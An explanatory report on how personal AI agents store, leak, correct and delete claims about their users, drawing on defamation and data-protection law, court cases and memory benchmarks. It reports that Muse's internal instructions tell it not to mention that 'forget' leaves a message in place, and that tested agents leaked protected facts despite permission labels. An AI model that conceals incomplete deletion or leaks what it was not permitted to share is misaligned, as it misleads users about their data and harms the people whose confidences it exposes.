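In *CIMemories*, the agent writes on the user's behalf. An agent may also have to answer other people's questions, which can put someone who confided in the user at risk. In an example from *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), Bob asks Charlie's agent what Alice said about her medical appointment. The agent may know the answer because Alice told Charlie, but that doesn't entitle Bob to it.

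Zhang and Ma simulated 50 people over 15 days of conversations. Their test of permissions had 73 requests that the agent should refuse and 71 that it should answer. They combined the two results so that an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything or revealing everything:

score = 2 × W × D / (W + D)

W is the share of forbidden requests where the agent withheld the fact, and D is the share of permitted requests it answered correctly. An agent that revealed the fact in 95% of requests of each kind would have W = 0.05 and D = 0.95, and would score 0.095 out of 1.

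When the five open models in the test were given exactly the right conversations, they revealed the protected fact in 75% to 99% of the forbidden requests. With ordinary search and memory systems, that fell to at most 19%, mostly because the agents failed to find the fact. With one exception, they also answered at most 3% of the permitted requests. Of the replies to forbidden requests that didn't leak the fact, only 0.6% were explicit refusals on grounds of permission. Better search could therefore make such an agent less private.

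Zhang and Ma then labeled each fact in the prompt with the correct answer about permission. The models still revealed the fact in 71% to 99% of requests where sharing it was forbidden. The largest model had only 32 billion parameters because the test was for assistants that run on a person's own device. A leading model might follow the labels much better. The conversations were also synthetic and assumed a single set of privacy norms.

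These results still support enforcing permissions in software. Integrity labels worked in the admission tests described earlier because code checked them, whereas here the model could read the label and ignore it. If the software removes Alice's appointment before building a prompt for Bob's request, the model can't reveal the appointment. This filter depends on who will receive the answer, so the software should identify the recipient first, then apply the filter before searching the memory.

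### What counts as defamation

The definition varies between countries and between American states, but a claim for defamation generally has four parts:

- a false statement of fact that would damage someone's reputation
- publication, which means that at least one person other than its subject received it
- fault, such as carelessness about whether it was true
- harm, which some laws presume for serious accusations

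*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling, adds that the statement must refer to the person suing and that the recipient would understand it as defamatory, though the recipient doesn't have to believe it. English law differs, which would matter if Maya moved to Leeds. She would have to show serious harm to her reputation, but the defendant would have to prove that the statement was true and could be liable even after taking care.

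The statement "A former landlord believes that Maya left owing two months' rent" is accurate if the landlord believes it. But under the *repetition rule*, a person who passes on someone else's accusation is generally liable as if they had made it themselves. In the English case Lewis v Daily Telegraph (1964), Lord Devlin treated hearsay in a libel case as equivalent to a direct statement. American law has much the same rule. A company that defends its agent's statement as true would therefore generally have to show that Maya owed the rent, not just that the landlord said she did.

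Hedging a claim doesn't reliably protect the speaker either. In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a speaker can't avoid liability just by putting "in my opinion" before a factual accusation. A landlord who says "I believe she left owing two months' rent" can likewise imply that there are records to prove it. In Kwon's experiments, adding "a user thinks" stopped every model from acting on a false claim, but the same words might do little to protect a company in court.

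Attribution is still worth keeping because it lets the recipient ask the landlord for evidence. It can also reduce the harm, since a reader who knows that the accusation comes from the other side of a dispute may give it less weight. The repetition rule has exceptions, such as the one for fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, but a private note about rent doesn't fit that exception.

### Telling Maya, a landlord or an employer

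Suppose the debt isn't real and the agent sends the accusation in item (b) or the conviction in item (e) to three recipients.

| Recipient | (b) "A former landlord believes Maya left owing rent" | (e) "Maya Okafor was convicted of fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Maya | No publication | No publication |
| A new landlord | Published, and probably defamatory despite the attribution | Published, and false about the applicant |
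| An employer | Published, and probably defamatory, though it may do less harm | Published, false about her, and likely to cost her the job |

The agent does not defame Maya by repeating a claim only to her, however bluntly, because no one else receives it. She can then dispute what others have written about her. The exception is a shared account or speaker, where someone else, such as her flatmate, may hear the answer.

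Keeping a false entry in the store isn't publication either. The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a case about mistaken identity much like item (e). A credit bureau had compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and marked anyone with a matching name as a possible match. The case covered 8,185 people, but the court let only 1,853 seek damages for the false alerts, because only their reports had gone to other businesses. It compared the remaining files to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. The case was about who may sue in federal court under a credit-reporting law, so it applies to agents only by analogy. Keeping a false entry is still risky because the agent may send it later.

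When the agent mentions the conviction in its message to the new landlord, having an accurate source doesn't protect it. The web page is true of the other Maya Okafor, but a landlord with an application from Maya will assume the agent means her. In Newstead v London Express Newspaper (1940), a newspaper had correctly reported that a man called Harold Newstead had been convicted of bigamy, and another Harold Newstead from the same part of London sued. The English Court of Appeal held that the newspaper could be liable, even though it had not meant him and its report was true of the other man. An American court would usually also require fault, but matching people by name alone might well count as carelessness.

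Suppose an employer asks Maya for background before an interview and her agent writes the briefing. An accusation of fraud is especially harmful here because it suggests she can't be trusted at work. Delaware and some other states don't require proof of financial loss for certain kinds of accusation, a doctrine called *defamation per se*. Tennessee doesn't presume harm, but Adams notes that evidence of emotional distress can be enough there. Even if the debt were real, telling the employer about it would usually be a privacy violation, since rent has little to do with the job.

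In both outgoing messages, the agent would be defaming the person it works for. If Maya read the draft and approved it, the company could argue that she consented, or that she sent the accusation herself. That argument is much weaker if the agent sent the message on its own or if she approved a long form without noticing one sentence. Software can help by holding any message that contains an accusation and showing her the accusing sentence separately.

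The agent can also defame third parties. Suppose Maya once said in anger that her old landlord stole her deposit, and the agent repeats this to her new landlord. If the claim is false, the old landlord might sue Maya, since the agent sent the message from her account on her behalf.

### What courts have decided about AI systems

Most of the court cases concern answers that a public chatbot or search page gave about someone. None of those discussed here involves a personal agent that used its memory to write about its user, so they apply to Maya only by analogy.

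| Case | False claim at issue | Court decision |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host had embezzled money | Judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Case may proceed, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the case may proceed, September 2026 |
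| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers were involved in scams | Temporary order against Google, 2026 |

The Walters case is the closest to an agent's ordinary work, because a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary accused Mark Walters, who had no part in the suit, of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it. According to Adams, the Georgia court considered whether a reasonable reader could have believed the statement and whether the journalist did. It also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. OpenAI's warnings to users counted in the company's favour.

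A company that runs an agent could put a similar warning in the chat window, but the new landlord would see only an email from Maya without the warning. The email would also look like a considered statement by someone who knows the facts. A disclaimer therefore seems a weaker defence for an agent that writes to other people than for a chatbot that answers its own user.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI models produced 22 false statements about him. Adams refused to dismiss the case, but the ruling has limited significance. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the alleged facts and asks only whether the claimant could possibly win, and Google had assumed for the purpose of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams allowed Starbuck to rely on the chatbot's "admission" that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. A model's account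 of its own past is poor evidence of what it did, and Google can challenge it later. The court also left the effect of disclaimers undecided because it didn't have enough evidence about which users saw them.

Fault was the other main issue. The parties agreed for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove *actual malice*, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He has to prove this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, not just that the company as a whole had the relevant information. He says he warned Google through public posts and two letters before the statements at issue appeared. Adams held that those warnings, and the allegation that the system invented sources, could support his case.

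In an American court, an ordinary person like Maya would usually have to prove only that the company was careless, and her agent's records could help her do it. If those records mark the debt "disputed" and the agent sends it to a landlord as a fact, the company can hardly argue that it had no sign of a problem. Some companies might respond by keeping less detailed records, but they would do better to make the software check a claim's status before sending it.

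Keene's case shows how a false attribution can make a false claim worse. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that a Google AI Overview, a summary shown above search results, cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence. He says the Wikipedia article did not say this. The television series about Keene tells how he befriended a suspected serial killer in prison to obtain a confession, so Google's system may have attached the other man's story to him. That would be a subject error, although the court has not established the cause.

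Keene complained in May 2025, and he alleges that false statements kept appearing until late September 2026, long after Google privately apologised. In his amended complaint of 14 October, he repeats the defamation claim with newer examples. According to Bot Mutiny, Google has argued that the overviews weren't statements of fact, because a disclaimer warned of mistakes and they were only a starting point for research. The court treated the presence of the disclaimer as a disputed fact, much as Adams did.

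In the Munich case, the overview had confused the two publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. ASIS International (2026) reports that Google didn't correct it after a cease-and-desist letter, and that the court rejected the argument that the content wasn't Google's own. Google's system had written a new text rather than listing links to other people's pages. That reasoning would also apply to an agent's summary of an inbox. But UTS (2026) notes that the decision is only preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting it.

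Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that allegedly claimed the state's attorney general was suing it. The case interests businesses because the company says it lost customers, and lost customers are easier to measure than damage to a reputation. Starbuck also sued Meta, over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he later dropped that case, so it offers little legal guidance.

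### Can the agent rely on the landlord's privilege?

The former landlord may have a defence that the agent lacks. *Qualified privilege* protects some honest statements between people who have a duty to exchange them or a shared interest in doing so, even if the statements are false. Employers' references are the usual example, and a landlord's reply to a letting agency might also qualify. The speaker loses the protection by acting with malice, and may lose it by telling people who have no need to know.

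This protection depends on the circumstances in which a statement is made, so it doesn't automatically cover repeating the statement elsewhere. Maya's agent isn't giving a landlord's reference, and she hasn't asked it to report on her. The company could argue that the new landlord has a legitimate interest in unpaid rent, but it would have to explain why an agent working for the applicant had a duty to pass on an accusation against her. The argument would be stronger if the agent worked for the letting agency and prepared a reference at its request. Even then, the agent should send the reference only to the landlord who needs it, and include the doubt about the claim and any denial from Maya.

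### The dispute over Section 230

American companies may have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that a provider or user of an online service doesn't count as the publisher or speaker of information that *another* "information content provider" supplied. This is the main reason people can't usually sue a social network over what its members post. The dispute depends on who counts as a content provider. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from an American law firm, cites both the rule and the definition, which covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

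A company that runs an agent can argue that it is immune because the landlord made the accusation and the agent only passed it on. The counterargument is that the company's model wrote the message, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating it. This counterargument looks stronger when the agent has changed the claim. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. An agent that rewrites "I believe she left owing two months' rent" as "Maya owes two months' rent" has removed the doubt and presented a past debt as a current one. An agent that attributes a stranger's conviction to Maya has created the false part itself.

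Even forwarding the landlord's exact words might not be safe. In Batzel v. Smith (2003), a man had forwarded an accusing email to a mailing list, and the same appeals court held that his immunity depended on whether he could reasonably have thought the writer had provided it for publication. The landlord wrote privately to a letting agency, so Maya's agent would have little reason to treat the message as provided for publication.

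The Starbuck ruling doesn't settle whether Section 230 covers text that a model generates, because Google's motion relied on publication, malice and damages, and Adams didn't decide the question. The law outside the United States gives no such protection, and Google lost a case in Munich. A company with users in several countries can't safely design its agent around Section 230, and successfully defending itself in an American court wouldn't get Maya the flat.

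## Correcting and deleting a false claim

Maya has the best chance of getting the flat if she catches the accusation before her agent sends it. Suppose she asks the agent to draft a letter to a landlord in Leeds, and the draft includes "I know there is still some rent outstanding from my last tenancy." She replies, "That's not true of me. I don't owe anyone rent."

The sentence reached the draft in stages. The agent had stored the landlord's claim, item (b). During consolidation, a model included the claim in a summary of Maya's housing situation but left out who had made it. The model that wrote the letter saw only the summary. If the agent deletes only the sentence, the mistake can recur in the next letter because the summary still contains the claim. If it also deletes the summary, it can rebuild it from the stored record. Even if it deletes the record too, it may read the email again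 and store the claim again.

### From a denial to a repair

"That's not true of me" can mean that Maya never owed the rent, that she has since paid it, that the landlord meant another tenant, or that the agent misread the note. These need different corrections, so if she hasn't made clear which she means, the agent should ask. Here she has said that she owes nothing now, which is enough to start the correction.

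1. Find every stored version of the claim. Searching for "rent" alone would miss an entry that mentions "arrears".
2. Follow the link to the original and compare the wording. If the agent caused the error, it can correct the entry from the email.
3. Find everything that relies on the claim, including summaries, inferences, drafts and plans.
4. Withdraw, rebuild or mark each of these.
5. Save a marker so that rereading the email doesn't restore the claim.
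6. Tell Maya what changed, what remains, and who has already received the claim.

For item (b), the repair looks like this:

| Item | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's email | Leaves it in the mailbox | Maya may need it to answer the landlord |
| Record of the landlord's claim | Marks it "disputed" and keeps it out of ordinary searches | The landlord did write it |
| Maya's denial | Stores it as a separate record | A later model needs both sides |
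| Housing summary | Rebuilds it from the other records | It also covers her move to Leeds |
| Draft letter | Removes the sentence and shows her the new draft | The sentence relied on the summary |
| Earlier replies that repeated the claim | Excludes them from consolidation | The agent could relearn the claim from its own words |

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that deleted content can reappear unless the system also deletes the messages derived from it, which is the reason for the last row. If the letter has already gone out, deletion cannot recall it, but the agent can draft a correction for Maya to send.

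The agent should accept deletion instructions only from the user. If someone else's email includes a request to forget Maya's coeliac result, the agent should treat that request as third-party text.

### What remains after the original is gone

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a summary can reveal after the message it drew on is deleted. Each of 200 invented users gave an agent a private code. The software copied the code into a summary and then deleted the original message. When asked once for each code, a small Qwen model gave it correctly for 68% of the users. An identical agent that had never received the codes got none right. The model also recovered no codes when the software removed every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages.

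That zero is a best case, since the software had a complete list of each summary's sources and the summaries were word-for-word copies. Fewer secrets survive in summaries that a model writes, but deletion is no more thorough. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attackers could extract a planted code from such summaries in 21% of cases before any deletion, and in the same 21% after the system had deleted the original text. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text, deleting the summary, and replacing the code with a redaction mark each reduced this to zero. This part of the study used only 50 chat histories, and a random code is much easier to search for than an accusation that someone can reword.

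Many systems do less than this when they "forget". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the usual method is decay, which makes old entries less likely to turn up in a search but still leaves them there for the right query. SurrealDB, a database company with a memory product for agents, says in its manual that the product's "forget" command keeps the history of old values unless the developer also selects "purge", and that records of past responses survive either way. A developer who doesn't read that page could easily promise users more thorough deletion than the software performs.

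Asking an agent in conversation to forget something is even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests six memory systems on 135 requests to forget, placed in 50 long invented dialogues. Some requests concerned a single fact, others a whole category such as medical information, and others a conclusion that the user had never stated. To pass, a system had to have stored the information, remove it when asked, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts, and not reveal the old information under trick questions. No system passed every check on more than 1.5% of the requests. They either left the information recoverable by simple attacks or deleted far too much. The standard is demanding, but the results are poor enough that a builder should connect "forget" to ordinary deletion code rather than leave it to the model that writes memories.

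### Truth maintenance

The third step of the repair, finding everything that relies on a claim, is much older than language models. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that stores its reasons along with its conclusions. At any moment each statement is either "in", which means the program has a valid reason to believe it, or "out". A reason has two lists, and it is valid when

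everything on list I is in, and everything on list O is out

A statement is in if at least one of its reasons is valid. List O allows the program to assume something until it learns otherwise. For Maya's letter, the lists could be:

| Statement | List I (must be in) | List O (must be out) |
|---|---|---|
| E: the email contains the landlord's note | – | – |
| R: the landlord believes Maya left owing rent | E | – |
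| S: Maya has unpaid rent (in the summary) | R | D |
| L: the sentence in the draft letter | S | – |

D is the statement "Maya denies owing rent". Before she objects, D is out and the other four statements are in. S was accepted on the landlord's word, which a good admission policy would have prevented. Once she objects, D is in, so S loses its only reason and goes out, and L goes out with it. R stays in, because her denial doesn't change what the landlord wrote.

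If S had a second reason, such as a bank statement showing two missed payments, it would stay in despite the denial. Doyle's program withdraws conclusions without erasing them, so if Maya later remembers that she does owe the rent, D goes out again and S returns without any new reasoning. Despite its name, the program doesn't establish the truth. It only keeps conclusions consistent with the reasons on record, and a bad reason supports a conclusion as well as a good one does.

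Several recent memory designs revive the idea. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces "in" and "out" with four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. When a hotel sells out, the note that it has rooms becomes superseded, a claim that relied on the note needs verification, and a decision to book there becomes historical only. The old text remains available for questions about the past. PACMI answered 3 of 300 test questions incorrectly. It answered 11 incorrectly when the team switched off the step that follows links between notes and the claims that rely on them, but the difference could be due to chance. The team also supplied the links by hand, so the test left out the hardest part of the job.

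The hard part is recording the reasons correctly. According to *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), computer scientists worked out long ago how to extend a retraction to everything that depends on it, provided the recorded reasons are right, but a language model's account of why it wrote something may be wrong. The paper proposes running the model again without the withdrawn evidence to see whether it still produces the same entry. For Maya, the agent would rebuild the housing summary without the landlord's note. If the new summary still mentions unpaid rent, the claim must come from another record, or the model is making it up.

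A system can also go wrong by withdrawing too much. *TRACE* (2026) proposes possible dependencies in one step and checks each against the original text in another, because two statements can share a topic without either depending on the other. In its example, a conversation about train travel doesn't cancel an existing itinerary, but a change of destination can cancel a recommendation for the old destination. Likewise, Maya's denial gives the agent no reason to withdraw her budget for the new flat. *Stashbird* (2026) applies a similar rule to deletion. The system keeps any item that has another source, deletes any that doesn't, and rebuilds the summaries that used either.

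### Why one deletion can spread so far

Since a model can't reliably report why it wrote an entry, the safest rule is to assume that the entry depends on everything the model read while writing it. This catches every real dependency, but also many false ones. *Forget the Lineage* applied the rule to a log of agent conversations. Deleting one message erased 58 derived memories on average, and deleting a random 1% of the messages erased about 75% of all derived memories.

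A short formula in *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains this. If a memory depends on *f* messages and the user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If a memory is based on 126 messages and 1% of all messages are deleted, the chance that all 126 remain is 0.99¹²⁶, or 28%. With four messages, it is 96%. The remedy is to show the model less text each time it writes a memory. In the paper, this cut the average number of messages behind a memory from 126 to 3.8, and the share of memories lost after a 1% deletion from 64% to 4%. A builder who wants corrections to be easy has to plan for them when designing consolidation.

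Even a complete deletion leaves the other evidence for a fact in place. *MemCut* (2026) deleted the messages in which users had disclosed 456 facts, together with everything derived from those messages. In 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the system and model, the fact could still be recovered from other evidence, nearly all of it in different conversations. This matters most for secrets that are true, because a false claim has less genuine evidence behind it. But people repeat false claims, and deleting the landlord's note would leave the new manager's email about Maya's rent in place.

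### A marker that stops the claim from coming back

The landlord's email is still in Maya's mailbox, so a background process may extract the same claim next week. To prevent this, the agent needs a record that it has rejected the claim.

Saleh and colleagues tried a strict way to keep deleted items from being written again. When an item was deleted, their software stored a *keyed hash* of it, a code that is computed with a secret key and doesn't reveal the original text. Before each new write, the software hashed the proposed entry and blocked the write if the two hashes matched. This always stopped the exact deleted text from being written again. But the filter compares exact characters, so an entry with one letter capitalized differently would get past it, as would "left two months in arrears" in place of "owes two months' rent". It also doesn't affect copies already in the store.

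For claims in ordinary language, the marker should identify the source instead of the wording. Every email has a message identifier, so the agent can record that it must not take claims about rent from the landlord's layer of that message. The check then rejects any paraphrase from the same email. The marker won't match the manager's email, which has a different identifier, so the agent also needs a short description of the rejected claim to compare with new ones. If the new email only repeats the accusation, the agent can mark it "disputed" without asking Maya again. If there is new evidence, such as a bank statement or a court's judgment, the agent should let it through and ask her about it.

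A readable marker such as "Maya denies owing her former landlord rent" preserves the subject she may have wanted to erase. SurrealDB's log avoids this by recording that someone used "forget" but omitting the query, which describes what to forget. A builder can use a readable marker for claims the user disputes and, for claims the user wants erased, keep only a hash of the email's identifier and the claim's category. The hash is less likely to catch the rumour when it arrives from someone else, and the agent should tell the user so.

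### Delete the record, or keep it as disputed?

If the agent keeps the landlord's claim as a disputed record, it can find the earlier note when the landlord writes again and remind Maya that she has already denied the debt. It can also explain where a mistake in an old letter came from. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) separates what an agent stores from what it uses, and links each replaced fact to its replacement. That suits a fact that has changed, but not a dispute like the one over the rent.

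However, anything in a store can leak. In the privacy tests described earlier, models leaked more as their stores grew, and a "disputed" label works only if the software enforces it. Some claims also have no further use, such as the fraud conviction in item (e), which is about a stranger. If it ever got into Maya's profile, the agent should erase it and keep only a marker that the page concerns someone else. For the rent claim, a sensible default is to keep a record marked as disputed and leave it out of ordinary searches, but Maya should be able to erase it whenever she likes.

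A user can decide what her assistant remembers, but her denial doesn't prove a claim false. How far the agent should accept the denial depends on the claim, as it does when the agent decides whether to admit a claim to memory.

- **A preference.** If Maya says she doesn't like jazz, Ben's email to the contrary loses immediately.
- **A diagnosis.** If she denies having coeliac disease, she can have the entry deleted, but the agent should first ask whether to stop avoiding gluten, because a misunderstanding could make her ill. It shouldn't write to a doctor that she tested negative.
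- **A court judgment.** If a court has ordered her to pay the rent, her denial changes nothing about the judgment. The agent can leave it out of her profile at her request. It can't truthfully write "no judgments" on her application.

### What users can see and delete

Most users depend on the controls their assistant's maker provides. Gemini users can edit the memory summary described earlier. When Anthropic brought memory to Claude's paid individual plans in October 2025, it let users read and edit the memory summary, pause memory, or reset it completely. ChatGPT users can delete saved memories separately from conversations. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reports from OpenAI's help pages that the memory summary built from a deleted chat can remain for 30 more days.

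An editable summary is enough to correct a wrong diet entry. For the landlord's accusation, Maya would also need to know which email it came from, whether other entries rely on it, and whether the assistant will read the email again.

A "forget" command can mislead users about what an agent has erased. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (6 October 2026) reports that asking Muse, Meta's personal agent, to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the message that contained it, and the message may remain visible in the chat. Muse's internal instructions tell it not to mention this or describe the message as something it failed to erase. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release of 7 December 2026 about work by the research institute Mila and by Mozilla, mentions what appears to be the same investigation but describes the finding differently.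 It says that "Forget" in one agent, which it doesn't name, hides messages from the user without erasing them.

The TIME article therefore supports "doesn't erase", but not "hides". The instruction to stay silent is arguably worse, since a user who knew about the leftover message could delete it too. TIME also found that Muse keeps files on the user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including their disputes, and updates these files every hour. If Muse rereads the surviving message during an update, it could restore what the user asked it to forget, although the article doesn't report this happening. Meta did not dispute the findings and told TIME that users stay in control of what Muse knows.

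Mila and Mozilla propose a standard card on which a company would state what its agent remembers and what users can view, edit and delete. The card would be even more useful with a line on what happens to summaries after their source is deleted.

### Accuracy and erasure under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union rights over such entries, and Britain kept the same core rules after leaving the EU. The regulation exempts purely personal activity, so Maya needs no legal basis to keep notes about her landlord. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides her agent.

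| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 5(1)(d) | Personal data must be accurate for its purpose, and the company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay |
| 16 | People can have inaccurate data about them corrected, and incomplete data completed, for example with a statement of their own |
| 17 | People can have data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent it relied on or the company no longer needs it |
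| 18 | While the company checks a disputed fact, the person can require it to store the data but mostly not use it |
| 19 | The company must tell those who received the data about a correction or erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

The company normally has a month to respond. These duties closely match the repair procedure. Article 18 corresponds to keeping a disputed record out of ordinary searches, and Article 19 is the reason to log who received the draft letter. A request to erase doesn't always succeed, because Article 17 has exceptions, including one for data needed for a legal claim.

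The landlord's note is data about Maya even if it is only an opinion, under the reasoning of the EU Court of Justice in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person. The comments were also the examiner's data, so by the same reasoning the note is also data about the landlord.

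Nowak couldn't use the right of correction to improve his wrong answers, since the script accurately showed what he knew on the day. But the court said there would be an inaccuracy if, for example, a mix-up attributed another candidate's answers to him (a subject error), or a comment didn't properly record what the examiner thought. An agent makes the second kind of error when it drops the landlord's "I believe". An attributed record of the landlord's belief can therefore be accurate even if the belief is wrong, and Maya's remedy is to add her denial. Britain's data protection regulator takes a similar view in its guidance, provided the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose opinion it is.

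The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against ChatGPT under the accuracy duty. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date. The Irish regulator received the case in September 2024 and was still working on it in March 2025. That month noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted of murdering two of his sons. The same answer included true details, such as his home town and the number of his children.

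Both complaints are about text that a model generated from its training, which a company can't edit like a database. An agent's memory is a database, so a company that stores "Maya owes two months' rent" can find the entry and change it. OpenAI's technical objection would be weak in that case.

### When an agent becomes a credit-reporting agency

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes strict duties on companies that sell information for decisions about people. A company is a *consumer reporting agency* if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others, for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis. The information can concern someone's reputation or way of life as well as credit, but it must be information that the recipient uses, or is expected to use, to decide on matters such as loans, insurance,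 jobs or housing.

| Situation | Does the Act probably apply to the company supplying the report or agent? |
|---|---|
| Maya's own agent drafts her application | No, it works for her and doesn't sell reports about her |
| The former landlord describes the landlord's own dealings with her | No, the Act excludes reports of first-hand dealings |
| A company sells landlords an agent that searches the web and rates applicants | Probably yes |
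| A landlord runs general software on applications it received | Probably not, though the details matter |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Fannie Mae, which supplied software that lenders used to assess borrowers, wasn't a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders assembled and evaluated the information. A company that only licenses an agent can cite that decision, but one that gathers the information itself will find it harder to rely on. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software rates candidates for employers, claiming that its ratings are consumer reports.

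An agency under the Act must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If Maya disputes an item, the agency must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever is wrong or can't be verified. This rule favours her more than the one for her own assistant, because the agency must delete an accusation that nobody can confirm. If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, she can add a short statement to her file.

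The Act also bars an agency from restoring a deleted item unless the item's source certifies that it is complete and accurate. The agency must notify the person within five business days of restoring it, and must have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing. A tenant-screening agent that rereads the same landlord's email every night, with no record of what was deleted last month, would have trouble meeting that last requirement.

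## Testing whether an agent confuses sources

Testing whether an agent keeps the landlord's claims apart from Maya's means counting how often it confuses them, because a few good demonstrations can't show this. Most published memory tests instead score a system's answers to questions about a long conversation. LoCoMo, from 2024, uses conversations between two people of up to 35 sessions. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Newer tests involve more speakers or examine what a system has stored.

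### Tests with many speakers

An agent in a group chat has to keep many people's statements apart, much as it does in a mailbox. For *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) generated about 120,000 messages between coworkers in four industries. Each test question comes from a particular member of the group, because the right answer can depend on who asks. For example, "token" may mean a piece of text to one coworker and a login credential to another.

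| System | All questions | Decisions that changed | Questions with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 46.0% | 17.8% | 77.1% |
| Keyword search | 43.2% | 25.2% | 78.0% |
| HippoRAG | 39.7% | 27.1% | 75.2% |
| A-Mem | 35.1% | 22.4% | 67.9% |
| MemGPT | 28.2% | 17.8% | 78.0% |
| Mem0 | 25.7% | 4.7% | 82.6% |

Keyword search over the original messages, which needs no model to build its store, beat four of the five memory systems. Mem0 did best on questions with no answer, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to how little it stores. All the scores are low partly because the team kept only questions that a search-based agent had failed to answer, so the scores don't show how often a system would fail on ordinary questions.

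A system can answer wrongly in this test because it confuses speakers, for example by reporting one member's preference as another's. The score alone doesn't show whether this happened, so the team also checked whether each system had retrieved the message with the answer. The systems failed to retrieve it in 41% to 79% of questions, and in another 7% to 24% they retrieved it but still answered wrongly.

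*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) covers friends, families and hobby groups instead of offices, with 1,031 questions about 43 invented groups of 4 to 30 people. One of its nine question categories tests whether a system can identify who expressed a view when two members plausibly could have. Four memory products scored between 0.25 and 0.46 out of 1 on these questions, while a store of the original messages scored 0.82. Owolabi attributes the low scores to systems that turn "Sarah said X about Mike" into a fact about Sarah, which is a subject error. An experimental system that filed each fact under the person it described scored 0.78. However, the questions can't fully separate the two kinds of error, because a person who expresses a view is both its speaker and its subject.

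*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EverMemBench, which is set in an office. It has five projects, each with about a million tokens of group chat, and 2,400 questions of nine kinds. Some ask for a single fact, some require applying a company rule, and some require writing in a particular employee's style. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns that even the scores for EverMemBench's three main groups of questions mix such different abilities.

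Two accounts of one EverMemBench result conflict. On questions that follow a person's work across several groups, Hu and colleagues report 26% accuracy "even with oracle evidence", meaning the model was given the right passages. Owolabi, citing the conference version, gives 26.5% for Gemini 3 Flash with the full conversation and 88.4% with only the right passages. The first account implies that models can't work out who did what, while the second implies that they mostly can once something has found the messages for them. A builder shouldn't rely on the 26% figure for either conclusion.

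SocialMemBench and EverMemBench also reward good inferences, but neither checks whether the store marks them as inferences. In SocialMemBench, members reveal 89% of the planted facts only through behaviour, complaints or evasions. EverMemBench tests whether a system can infer what an employee is good at.

Zheng and colleagues ran SpeakerMem-R1, the design that records speaker and subject separately, on all three tests. It scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench, 69.2% on SocialMemBench and 61.9% on EverMemBench, which was 3.3, 12.4 and 9.4 points above the best established method they tried on each. On GroupMemBench and EverMemBench, that method was keyword search. The lead depends on the language model. When the team replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6-luna, keyword search scored higher than SpeakerMem-R1 on GroupMemBench, 46.2% to 42.7%. On SocialMemBench, DeepSeek scored 69.4% when given the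 whole conversation, so the memory system saved tokens there but didn't improve the answers.

### Tests that examine the store

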